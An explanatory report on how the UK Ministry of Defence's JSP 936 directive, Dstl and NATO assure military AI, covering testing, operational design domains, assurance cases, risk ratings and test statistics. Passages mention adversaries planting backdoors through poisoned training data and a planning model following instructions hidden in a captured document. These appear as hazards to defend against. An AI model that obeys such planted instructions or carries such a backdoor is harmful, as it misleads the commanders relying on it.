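# How the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO Assure Military AI

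## What does it mean to assure a military AI system, and who does it in the UK and NATO?

Assuring a military AI system means producing and judging evidence that armed forces can rely on it for a stated use. These systems range from language models that help with personnel work to software that picks out vehicles in drone footage or steers an uncrewed vehicle. The main British rulebook is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. NATO has its own principles for military AI, and bodies responsible for putting them into practice.

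### The terms, on one example

Suppose a model looks for military vehicles in pictures from a drone. Its specification requires it to find nine out of ten lorries in daylight pictures taken from below 500 metres. (The figures in this example are invented.)

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a short 2021 guide from Dstl, the research laboratory of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), gives definitions of testing, verification and validation that apply well here. A test checks a single function against a pass mark. For example, a model might be shown 1,000 daylight pictures of lorries and pass if it recognises at least 900. Verification means checking the product against its specification, usually through many such tests. Validation means checking it against what the user needs.

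Suppose the user is an analyst who has to warn a patrol about vehicles on the road ahead. The model finds 930 of the 1,000 lorries, so it passes verification. It also marks every tractor and hay trailer as a lorry, and by the second day the analyst has stopped looking at the alerts. The specification set no limit on false alarms, so verification could not catch this fault, but validation with a real analyst would have. Dstl uses a fourth term, evaluation, for an overall judgement that combines many tests with trial use. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation are together abbreviated as TEVV.

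Assurance uses that evidence to tell a commander whether they can rely on a system for a particular job. The same model, with the same test results, might be reliable enough to draw an analyst's attention to open roads in daylight but not to choose what to strike. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Communication matters because a test report provides no assurance if the commander never sees it. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) borrows a wider definition, which also covers whether the system is lawful and fits the values of the organisation using it.

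Certification is narrower and more formal than assurance. An authorised body decides that a system or process meets a published standard and issues a certificate. Before the vehicle model could be certified, someone would have to write a standard for image recognition in drones and authorise a body to apply it. Assurance can go ahead without such a standard or body.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk, which Dstl breaks down into how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and how many systems will run for how long. A few drones on a training area need less evidence than a thousand drones in a war. The evidence can come from how the developers worked and from the finished product. But Dstl says nobody has yet worked out what level of assurance matches a given level of risk.

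### Why machine learning strains software assurance

Engineers who assure conventional software rely on a chain of requirements. They break down what the whole system has to do into what the software has to do, then into how the software will do it, and finally into code, with tests to match. Anyone can then trace a requirement to the code that meets it, or a piece of code back to the reason it exists.

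The UK Ministry of Defence concedes in JSP 936 that in machine learning the chain often breaks at the level of "how". No line of code in the vehicle model deals with a lorry half under a tree. Training adjusted many numbers until the model's answers on example pictures were mostly right, and whatever it learned about trees is somewhere in those numbers. Dstl points out that labelled pictures stand in for a written rule, so the training data are the nearest thing to a detailed requirement. If the data contain no lorries under trees, the requirement is missing too, and no reviewer will find the gap by reading code. The same break means that when a test fails, the engineers know something is wrong but not what to change.

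Single outputs are also hard to predict. An engineer can often work out from ordinary code that a certain input will always lead to a certain result, but the tester of a learned model has to rely mostly on statistics. If the vehicle model gets 300 randomly chosen pictures right in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 1%. A model that erred on 1% of pictures would get through 300 without a mistake only about one time in twenty. To support a claim of less than one error in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 pictures without a mistake. Both claims hold only if the pictures in service resemble those in the test, and even then the tester cannot tell which picture the model will get wrong.

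The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) responds by judging the system on its overall record. It argues that staff may be unable to explain a single decision, but can use test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to learn the level of risk and decide whether the benefit is worth it. Some systems can tolerate wrong individual outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable. This argument is fair for a model that prompts an analyst, who will look at the picture anyway, but much weaker where a single mistake can kill someone. The MOD accepts that in some applications the uncertainty is too great and its staff must not use AI at all.

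Updating a model can also make it worse at tasks it used to do well. If developers retrain the vehicle model on pictures of snow, it might get better at snow but worse at dusty tracks, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Changes to conventional software can break things too, but engineers can usually trace which other parts depend on the lines they edited. Retraining can change numbers throughout the model, so after each update testers have to repeat the old tests, a practice known as regression testing, as well as run new ones. Moving a model to different hardware can also affect its performance, according to Dstl. Developers often train a model on big computers and then run it on a smaller chip that stores numbers less precisely, so a good score in the laboratory gives only limited confidence in the same model aboard the drone.

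Leaving the model unchanged doesn't solve this either. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because the data, the adversary or the setting has changed.

The MOD tells its staff to keep applying the older methods and to add to them where AI differs. One way to do so, according to Dstl, is to wrap the model in a simple conventional program that can replace a failed output with a safe default. Engineers can assure that program in the traditional way, and the model then needs somewhat less assurance. It still needs some, because a system that spends most of its time in a safe default state isn't much use.

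### What the military setting adds

Military testers have to plan for an opponent who wants the model to fail and will keep trying new ways to cause that, whereas civilian testers can often treat deliberate attack as unusual. Dstl therefore separates inputs expected in normal use from those caused by broken equipment, such as a faulty camera, and those created by an attacker. For the vehicle model, attacks might include netting, odd paint or plywood decoys. An adversary can also attack much earlier, by altering a small part of the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only in particular circumstances. For example, the model might overlook any lorry with a certain mark on its roof. Ordinary tests will probably miss this flaw because the testers don't know which mark to try.

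Data are scarce as well. Photographs of a particular enemy launcher, under camouflage, in winter, are much harder to find than photographs of family cars. In 2018, *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018), whose lead author worked at Dstl, already listed the supply of defence-relevant data among the things to improve. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a deal in August 2026 gave Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, allowing it to train its military systems on battlefield data from there. This should help, but the data will mostly cover the terrain and equipment of that war, and a model for the Arctic or the desert will still need other pictures.

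The shortage makes testing harder because testers need images that were not used to train the model. Each rare image set aside for testing leaves one fewer for training. Developers can fill gaps with simulated images, but a model may respond to features that a person would not notice, so a simulation that looks realistic to its makers may still cause the model to make errors.

Secrecy makes outside checking harder. Under JSP 936, a model built with classified data takes at least the same classification, and sometimes a higher one because a collection of data can reveal more than its separate items. This limits who may test the model. Karner and colleagues, who carried out 15 interviews with officials and companies in 2025, found that defence and security organisations struggle to explain their requirements to outside firms, let alone share data with them. Independent testing is most valuable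 for systems whose mistakes would be most serious, but these are often the systems that the fewest outsiders can access.

### Operational design domains and assurance cases

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers designed a system to work and have shown that it does. For the vehicle model, it might be daylight, heights below 500 metres, temperate farmland, no snow and one type of camera. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) says that nobody should expect a system to be reliable outside its ODD, and that errors will happen even inside it. The ODD is especially useful when the MOD buys a civilian product. A crop-inspection drone's ODD doesn't include jamming, smoke or enemy fire, so the buyer has to find out how far these reduce its performance. It can be difficult to notice when a system has left its ODD. Height and time of day are easy to check, but it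 is much harder to judge whether a valley looks enough like those in the training pictures, and Dstl doesn't claim to have a reliable way to do this.

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Its main claim might be that the vehicle model is dependable enough to prompt an analyst within its ODD. Smaller claims support it, such as that the training pictures cover the ODD, that detection remains reliable at dusk, and that analysts can cope with the false alarms. Each of these rests on evidence such as test results or trial reports. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written by the consultancy Adelard under contract to Dstl, provides patterns for such arguments, designed for systems with machine-learning parts. A good case also includes the results of attempts to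 make the system fail. Dstl advises that a team that has found no negative evidence probably hasn't looked hard enough.

The flexibility of assurance cases causes difficulty, particularly for certification, because two competent reviewers can read the same argument and disagree about whether it is convincing. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that this problem came up in discussions with interested parties. Ideally, every auditor would reach the same result on the same case, but objective criteria for that are hard to write, and guidelines differ even on how to lay a case out. An assurance case can therefore be useful to a commander who knows the system and the people who built it, but still be a weak basis for a certificate that people without that knowledge have to trust.

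### Who does what, and who can insist

Of the relevant organisations, only the MOD has real power to compel, and its reach is limited. Its directive, JSP 936, is departmental policy, not an Act of Parliament. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. The directive binds MOD staff, and it applies to suppliers through their contracts, since MOD teams must demand evidence of competence from them.

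The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) shows that no single office in the ministry is in charge of AI. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) writes the policy, and projects with the highest ethical risks must go to it. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) runs common AI services and supplies expertise. Under the directive JSP 936, staff who need technical direction "should" contact the DAIC, so its influence is mostly advisory. In 2026 the DAIC also published a handbook for people working under the directive, and the law firm Burges Salmon has described it for suppliers. Each main MOD organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who has the authority to insist on assurance in day-to-day work.

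Dstl researches assurance methods and lends staff to the DAIC. It can't require anyone to use those methods, and it recommends its guide for casual reading.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a civilian government body that tests frontier models, today's most capable general-purpose models. JSP 936 gives it no say over military systems. In a 2026 letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the Ministry of Defence's leaders promised to work with AISI on ways to evaluate any supplier's model quickly.

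NATO's members agree strategies and principles together, and each then applies them through its own rules. The MOD uses its own five ethical principles, which it describes as closely aligned with NATO's six. The Data and AI Review Board (DARB) is responsible for putting NATO's principles into practice. Its members come from government, universities, companies and civil society, and it began work on a certification standard in February 2023, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*. Such a standard isn't binding until a government or buyer adopts it. DIANA, NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, runs competitions for companies with new technology and has a network of affiliated test centres. Companies choose whether to apply, and DIANA can't tell a member's armed forces what to test or buy.

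### Chronology

- October 2021: NATO's first AI strategy, with its six principles
- June 2022: the UK's Defence AI Strategy and the MOD's five ethical principles
- October 2022: the DARB
- July 2024: NATO's revised AI strategy
- November 2024: JSP 936, Part 1

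## What does the UK's directive on dependable AI require?

JSP 936 has two parts. Part 1, the directive, came out in November 2024 and is public. Part 2, the guidance on how to comply, is not public. Staff must apply the directive from the moment someone sees that AI might be useful until the system goes out of service.

The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, a team must test its system across its whole operational design domain (ODD), but should provide evidence that it has tested enough. Even the compulsory requirements allow some flexibility. In a covering note, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Organisations that cannot meet a requirement are to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

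To see what the rules mean in practice, suppose an army brigade wants a language model to draft courses of action for its planning staff. A course of action is an outline plan, such as crossing a river at the northern bridge by night while a smaller force pretends to attack in the south. Staff usually prepare several, and the commander picks one. The model takes the brigade's orders and intelligence reports and produces three drafts in a few minutes. This example is realistic, as *The Defence AI Playbook* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) includes case studies on AI-assisted operational planning and on large language models.

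### Dependability and scope

The UK Ministry of Defence judges dependability by how far a user can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context, but it offers no scale for measuring this. Confidence in the system must match how much people rely on it, and whoever owns the risk must keep judging whether the evidence is good enough.

The amount of evidence needed can therefore change while the model stays the same. If the brigade's planners use the drafts to start a discussion and then write their own plan, they rely on the assistant very little. If the brigade later cuts its planning staff from twelve people to four because the assistant does the drafting, it relies on the assistant heavily, and last year's evidence may no longer be enough.

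The directive mainly covers software that the MOD develops or buys for a specific defence need. Its examples include tools that develop courses of action, object recognition in surveillance, and language models for personnel work. It excludes public search engines and predictive text on phones. It also excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot, but only where the risk from the material they produce is low.

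People could fail to meet that last condition without realising it. The directive does not cover an officer who uses an office chatbot to tidy up a leave rota. If the officer then asks the chatbot to plan a river crossing, the risk is no longer low and the exclusion no longer applies. But nobody bought the chatbot for planning, and there is no project team to carry out the assessments the directive requires.

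The MOD publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so one team might deliver an idea responsibly while another fails with the same idea. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team following the process will find a way. Under the directive, the MOD therefore presumes that it can build a proposed system, and relies on later steps to stop those that can't be delivered ethically.

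### The five ethical principles

The principles come from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a Ministry of Defence policy statement that followed 18 months of consultation with more than 100 experts. The directive repeats the principles word for word and attaches duties to each.

Human-centricity means assessing a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. Teams must identify everyone it affects, and the MOD expressly includes the targets of military action. For the planning assistant, that means the planners, the soldiers who carry out the plan, enemy soldiers, and the families living beside the northern bridge. The MOD distinguishes harm from the intended military effect, so teams assess what a plan does besides hurting the enemy.

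Under the principle of responsibility, teams must state where people exercise control and who is accountable for the results in every agreed context of use. The commander is accountable for approving the plan, but it is harder to say who is accountable for the choice of old plans that the model learned from, or for an intelligence report that it left out of its summary. The MOD expects the governance chain to name someone for each of these factors.

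Understanding means each group knows enough about the system for its own role. A planner, for example, needs to know that the model can convincingly describe a bridge that doesn't exist, but not how the model works inside. Because some models are hard to explain, the 2022 policy calls for the ability to audit either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people accountable for the system. For a language model, that will mostly mean auditing the outputs.

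To mitigate bias and harm, teams must analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias. The MOD's main worry is discrimination between groups of people, which is a danger in personnel software. Skewed data can also cause military harm. For example, a planning assistant trained mostly on old plans from exercises in which Britain controlled the air may be too ready to move columns of vehicles in daylight.

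Reliability covers three properties. A reliable system performs within acceptable limits, a robust one responds sensibly to inputs its designers didn't intend, and a secure one withstands both accidents and attacks. Teams must set performance targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them. They must also limit its behaviour, such as by place, time or function. For example, the planning assistant might be able to write drafts but have no connection to the network that carries orders.

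These principles can conflict, and the MOD says teams will almost always have to balance them. For example, a long explanation attached to every draft would help planners understand it, but it would take time to read, and a tired planner may skip it and go straight to the map.

In the 2022 policy, the MOD also says that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, but this can consist of setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand, with nobody supervising each shot. The MOD gives the example of a ship that may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles before a person could react. This is persuasive on the open sea, where very little else approaches at that speed, but limits set an hour earlier are a much weaker form of control on a road that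 refugees also use. The MOD's ethics advisory panel, which helped shape the five principles, had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

### Rating the risk and getting approval

The UK Ministry of Defence applies the principles to decisions through an ethical risk assessment. Teams must take legal advice and carry out the assessment at the start of a project, then repeat the assessment whenever a change in scope or outputs alters the risk. Part 2 provides five opening questions about what the team wants to achieve, why it wants to use AI, whom the system might affect, where people will use it and how it might fail. *The UK's AI Principles*, a training card made with Dstl, reproduces these questions.

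For the planning assistant, "It writes plans faster" is a good answer to the "why" question only if planners currently run out of time. The question about failure covers disuse as well as misuse, so the team also has to consider what happens if planners ignore the assistant.

Each use then gets an overall rating based on how likely and how severe harm would be. This rating determines who must approve the project.

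| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A body that oversees defence as a whole, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The MOD organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

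Even a Critical project reaches a minister only by exception. The training card lists four ratings and omits Severe, so a team that used only the card could misjudge where its project belongs. A project's ethical rating can send it to senior officials even if its cost is well below the financial threshold for their attention.

The approval level should depend on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Before any safeguards, the team might rate the planning assistant as Severe, because a bad plan can kill many soldiers. The team then adds two safeguards. A planner checks every draft against the map, and a conventional program rejects any route over a bridge too weak for tanks. With both working, the team rates the remaining risk as Moderate, and the Army itself can approve the assistant.

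Basing approval on the risk that remains after safeguards spares a small number of senior people from reviewing almost every system, and it gives teams a reason to make their systems safer. But the lower rating is accurate only if the safeguards work as assumed. By the third week of an exercise, the planner may be checking only one draft in five, which would mean that the official who approved the system was too junior for the actual risk. An approver would do well to ask for evidence that the safeguards work before accepting the rating. The directive supports such a request because it requires senior leaders to keep adequate evidence for their decisions about risk.

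Under the directive, AI merits "special attention" when it is used in kinetic effects, which broadly means the use of physical force, or in novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer such projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership", but it is unclear whether that condition applies to all projects or only to those outside the two special categories. *The UK's AI Principles* takes the stricter view that the special uses always go up for further review. The directive also doesn't define kinetic effects. Two sensible teams could classify the planning assistant differently, because it fires no weapons itself but its drafts lead to people firing them.

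The most forceful rule for a running system is the duty to halt. If severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk, staff must safely stop development or deployment until they can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Suppose two of the assistant's last ten drafts sent tanks past a hospital. Whether this triggers the duty depends on the bounds the team wrote down in advance. The directive does not name the person who gives the order to stop. A safe halt also requires planners who can still do the job by hand, which is one reason the MOD wants training to cover older methods.

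The executive board of each main MOD organisation must send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. *Laying the Groundwork*, a 2025 Ministry of Defence report, adds that organisations manage risks at the lowest appropriate level, so most decisions are not escalated far.

### Technical duties

Suppose the brigade's developers further train an existing language model on 4,000 courses of action from past exercises. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a hazard analysis to identify the dangers the AI introduces, including ways the data could be wrong. The assistant might refer to a bridge that doesn't exist, fail to account for the tanks' fuel, or follow an instruction the enemy hid in a captured document. Any new hazard must be reported to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, because the fix may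 belong in another part of it. For example, a program could check for nonexistent bridges by looking up every crossing in the map database.

The team must also keep three separate sets of data. Developers use training data to build the model and test data to decide when it has learned enough. An independent team then uses verification data to check the model. Civilian engineers usually call the second set "validation data" and the third "test data", so a supplier and an MOD team can easily misunderstand each other.

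Developers need someone else to check their work because they repeatedly look at the test results and adjust the model until its score improves, and some of that improvement won't carry over to new problems. A single exercise may also produce thirty nearly identical drafts of the same river crossing. If developers split all 4,000 plans at random into three sets, the same crossing will probably appear in every set, and the model can score well by memorising it. They can avoid this by keeping all the plans from one exercise in the same set. The directive says only that teams "should" collect verification data separately from training data where possible, which goes some way towards preventing the problem.

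The assistant's ODD might be a single brigade fighting on land in northern Europe, with orders in English. Tests must cover all of it, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases, such as an order that contradicts itself. Teams must also show that the system handles inputs from outside its ODD safely. If someone asks for an amphibious landing, the assistant should refuse or at least give a clear warning. This is difficult for a language model because it will write a fluent answer to almost anything, so the planner can't tell from the prose that the model is working outside its ODD.

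An adversary may deliberately push a system out of its ODD, and the MOD wants teams to think carefully about what happens next. A system can "fail safe", for instance by stopping, or "fail operational", which means it keeps working in some form. Stopping does little harm with the planning assistant, because the staff can go back to maps and pens, but if a ship's missile defences stopped, the ship would be exposed to attack.

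The directive requires regression tests after an update, so developers who retrain the assistant on a new doctrine for drone warfare must rerun the old river-crossing tests. They must also involve users in the testing, because a change that improves the average draft might make bad drafts harder for planners to spot.

In service, staff must monitor whether conditions are still inside the ODD and whether performance is still acceptable. The directive requires them to do this at an "appropriate" rate but doesn't define it further. Monitoring conditions is fairly simple, because the brigade will know if it is sent somewhere outside the ODD, such as the mountains. Performance is much harder to monitor. The commander picks one of several courses of action, so nobody finds out whether the others would have worked. Even the chosen plan may succeed because of luck or fail because of the weather.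 The brigade would probably need experienced planners to check a sample of drafts regularly for flaws. Similarly, the MOD recommends that a subject expert make additional checks on outputs that support important or risky decisions.

Finally, teams must identify AI-based digital systems as such, and any product made with the help of AI must state this clearly. Each of the assistant's drafts would therefore carry a label, and planners should know of other sources they could consult. The MOD followed this rule in the directive itself, noting that AI helped to produce the cover page and foreword and that humans wrote the rest. However, labelling documents does not create a register of where AI has been used. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

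### "Assurance risk" and the comparison with humans

Section 9 of the directive covers "assurance risk", the UK Ministry of Defence's term for risk that comes from the assurance process itself. Its causes include imprecise requirements, excessive complexity and behaviour that changes over time. The planning assistant has a high assurance risk because nobody can write an exact specification of a good plan, and two experienced colonels may disagree about whether a particular draft is good. Even if the assistant were excellent, the team would therefore struggle to prove it.

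The MOD must not adopt AI for a particular use if the assurance risk is too great. This is one of the strongest rules in the directive, but it is also among the hardest to apply because the MOD doesn't say how much risk is too great. The assistant probably passes as long as planners read and rework its drafts. A version that sent orders straight to uncrewed vehicles during a battle probably wouldn't pass, because its drafts would be just as doubtful but would be acted on without review.

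Where the risk is tolerable, teams that use AI to replace an older technology or a human decision may be able to argue that it is no riskier than what it replaces. The MOD's example is planning routes for vehicles, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a person did the planning. Teams must also consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent", which seems to mean at least as good overall, though perhaps worse in some respects.

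This argument has a lot of merit, because human planners make mistakes and rejecting a better tool for being imperfect would also lead to deaths. But it depends on knowing how often human planners fail, and the directive doesn't require anyone to measure that. Nor can existing targets be used instead if the old method never had any, and a brigade probably has no target for the share of its plans that contain a serious flaw.

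Measuring this properly takes more work than one might expect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that umpires examine 60 courses of action by human planners and find a serious flaw in six. That is 10%, but with so few plans the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. The umpires then examine 60 drafts from the assistant and again find six with serious flaws. The two rates match, but the margin of error on the difference between them is about eleven percentage points in either direction, so the assistant could really be making serious mistakes twice as often as the humans.

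To show with 95% confidence that the assistant is no more than two percentage points worse, the team would need about 2,800 plans from each side. That would give the test an 80% chance of succeeding if the two are in fact equal. Giving both sides the same problems would reduce the number, but it would probably still be in the hundreds. The umpires also shouldn't know who wrote each plan, because a language model's smooth prose could earn its plan marks it doesn't deserve.

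Even a well-measured average error rate can mislead. Ten brigades using the same assistant may all make the same mistake, which an enemy could discover and prepare for, whereas planners working without it will make different ones. The number of drafts also matters. If planners go from reviewing three drafts a week to thirty, and 10% are still seriously flawed, they have to catch about three flawed drafts a week instead of about one every three weeks.

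It would be better to compare planners who have the assistant with planners who don't. This fits the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, which makes teams of people and machines the default approach, and the directive's advice to judge AI within the system around it. It is also a harder test for the assistant, because the brigade's plans could get worse even if the assistant's drafts were as good as a human's. This could happen if the staff stopped thinking of their own options.

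### What the text leaves open

The directive contains no numerical thresholds for acceptable error rates, sufficient testing or the difference between a Major risk and a Severe one. For the risk ratings, *The UK's AI Principles* refers teams to JSP 892, the MOD's general policy on risk. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because no single number would suit everything from personnel software to missile defence. Teams must set their own targets, but one team could allow serious flaws in 15% of drafts and another in 1%, and both could comply if the people who own the risk were content. The directive would give an outside reviewer little basis for objecting that 15% was far too high.

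The directive also allows for cases in which compliance isn't possible. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the answer "tailoring": the team must assess the extra risk of not meeting a requirement and then manage it. The planning assistant would need this straight away. Teams must record where their data came from, right back to the point of collection. The brigade can do that for its 4,000 plans, but probably not for the vast quantity of text that the original developer used to build the model. (The directive has further rules for AI from suppliers and allies.)

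Tailoring is sensible, since otherwise the MOD could hardly use large language models. But it conflicts somewhat with the rule in section 9. Missing evidence is a reason to tailor the requirements but can also be a reason not to adopt AI, and the directive doesn't specify when each applies. Whoever approves the project will probably have to decide, which makes the risk rating even more important.

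Many of the missing details were meant to be in Part 2, which the MOD planned to develop during 2024. In the meantime, it gave staff preliminary materials, including a framework for managing ethical risk and questions to ask at each stage of a system's life. *Supporting Resources*, a page from the same training site as the card, now lists Part 2 as the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and says it isn't currently available to the public. Besides the five opening questions, the toolkit contains a tool for identifying the people a system affects and a one-page question sheet for each principle. *Principles into Practice*, another card on the site, mentions short guides to consulting the people affected. These materials all seem useful for working through the ethical questions, but none seems to set thresholds a system must meet, although outsiders can't check this.

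The Defence AI Centre's public 2026 handbook fills part of the gap with templates and a map of the assurance process. Its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker summarised it in *AI and Defence* for the law firm Burges Salmon. In their 2026 letter to staff, the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) also listed developing a legal and ethical framework for AI as a task. The MOD had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by November 2026.

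## What has Dstl's research added to methods of testing AI?

Dstl's research has shaped the Ministry of Defence's rules in at least one place. Under the ministry's directive JSP 936, teams should show that the data behind a model are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In a footnote, the ministry credits those four properties to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of the methods then available for producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. The directive cites the version published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021. Rob Ashmore worked at Dstl and did the research as a visiting fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, where his two co-authors worked.

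### From the survey to the directive

The survey divides a model's life into four stages. For each stage, it lists "desiderata", the properties that the stage's products need before anyone can build a convincing assurance case on them. It identifies 14 desiderata and 35 problems that the researchers considered unsolved.

| Stage | What the stage should produce | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | 11 |
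| Model learning | A model that is performant, robust, reusable and interpretable | 10 |
| Model verification | Evidence that is comprehensive, contextually relevant and comprehensible | 8 |
| Model deployment | A model in service that is fit for purpose, tolerated and adaptable | 6 |

In the earlier example of a model that detects lorries in drone pictures, the developers collect and label pictures, train the model, test it on pictures held back from training, and then connect it to the drone's camera and watch how it performs. If it fails the tests, they go back to the data or the training.

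Relevant data match the place and job the model is for. In the survey's example, German road signs are the wrong data for a car on British roads. Complete data cover the right combinations of features. If every lorry in the training pictures is on a road and every tractor is in a field, the model may learn to recognise roads instead of lorries. Balanced data contain enough of each class, and accurate data have sound measurements and labels. Labelling can be difficult because two careful people may disagree about whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

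Balancing the data can make a model's overall error rate in testing differ from its rate in the field. The MOD suggests that the data might need to over-represent rare classes so that the model learns them properly. Suppose missile launchers make up 1% of vehicles in the field but half of a balanced test set, and the model misses 20% of launchers and 1% of lorries. (The figures in this and later calculations are invented.) It misses 10.5% of vehicles in the test set but only about 1.2% in the field. Both figures are correct, but a commander could not tell from either that the model misses one launcher in five. Ashmore and colleagues therefore suggest measuring performance separately for each class, or weighting the results.

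Under the directive, teams should demonstrate the four properties, but the survey lists much of how to do so as unsolved. In 2019 there was no general way to detect a backdoor hidden in data, to prove that simulated images represent the real world, or to measure how completely a data set covers the conditions of use. Later research may have narrowed these gaps, but the directive doesn't tell teams which methods to use.

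Test coverage is similarly difficult to judge. The MOD wants teams to support a claim that they have tested enough with measures such as how much of the model's internal structure the tests exercised. For a neural network, that could mean the share of its artificial neurons that the test pictures activated. Ashmore and colleagues found several such measures but nothing showing how useful a given level of coverage is in practice, so they thought it impossible to set a threshold. If a team reported 80% coverage, a reviewer would have no basis for calling it good or bad.

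The researchers also wanted test evidence to apply to the conditions in which people will use the model. Some mathematical methods can prove that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will alter the model's answer. But they measure change in the numbers that make up the picture, so the proof reveals little about how the model will perform in fog. Tools for testing self-driving cars add artificial fog or lens distortion to a picture and check that the answer stays the same, which works even if nobody knows the right answer. The survey found no general framework for doing this outside driving, so a military team would probably have to build its own version for smoke or camouflage netting.

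A model is "tolerated" if the rest of the system can survive its occasional mistakes. One approach is to run several models and compare their answers. If two models each miss 1% of lorries and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same lorry only once in 10,000 times. But if both learned from pictures with no lorries under trees, they will probably miss the same lorries. Ashmore and colleagues listed another unsolved problem: how independent models can be when they share data.

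### What the short guide adds

Dstl's 2021 guide to assurance, which cites the survey, turns some of this research into advice for non-specialists. It advises them to look at the loss function, the score that training is meant to reduce. If the loss function treats a missed launcher and a false alarm as equally bad, the developers have made a military decision, perhaps without noticing. Dstl also suggests running most or all of the tests on the hardware that will be used in service, and having several people label the same pictures to see where they differ, though the extra labelling costs money.

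Dstl's guide counts inputs from broken sensors and from attackers as part of the operational domain, meaning the inputs to expect in use. But the survey by Ashmore and colleagues defined them as separate sets, and the MOD's directive treats enemy action as something that can push a system out of its operational design domain (ODD). A team that says it has tested "the whole domain" may therefore have included deliberate attacks or left them out, and a reviewer needs to ask which.

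Two autonomous vehicles might each work well alone but block each other when they meet, and Dstl says there are no good answers yet to this problem. It is unclear which maker should change its design. Programming every vehicle to give way doesn't settle the matter, because standing still can be dangerous and an enemy could exploit the rule to stop a convoy.

The assurance guide is still dated December 2021, before large language models became common in offices, although Dstl has added new sections to its more general guide, *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning* (2025).

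### How many tests are enough?

Dstl describes this as a difficult question, and it is difficult for a whole system, but ordinary statistics gives an exact answer for one narrow claim. Suppose the MOD wants evidence that the vehicle model fails on fewer than 1% of pictures, and testers choose pictures independently and at random from those the model will process in service.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* pictures in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance of 298 successes in a row is 5.004%, and of 299 is 4.95%. So 299 is the smallest number of failure-free tests that supports a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 300 is the rounded figure. A model with a failure rate of 1% or more would rarely pass, but a pass doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model is good enough.

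If the testers allow one failure, they need more pictures. The chance of at most one failure is 0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, which first falls below 5% at 473 pictures. If they allow two failures, they need 628 pictures.

The testers have to choose between these plans before they start. If they intend to use 299 pictures, see one failure, and then decide to carry on to 473, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.6%. Resubmitting a model raises the chance of a wrongful pass even more. If a supplier brings ten successive versions, none with a true failure rate below 1%, and each is tested on a fresh set of 299 pictures, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A reviewer who sees only the successful test would not know about the failed attempts, so the record needs to include them.

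Good models can also fail the test. A model that errs on 0.5% of pictures, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 without a mistake. Under the plan that allows one failure in 473, its chance of passing is about 32%. A buyer who wants to avoid rejecting good models has to pay for a larger test.

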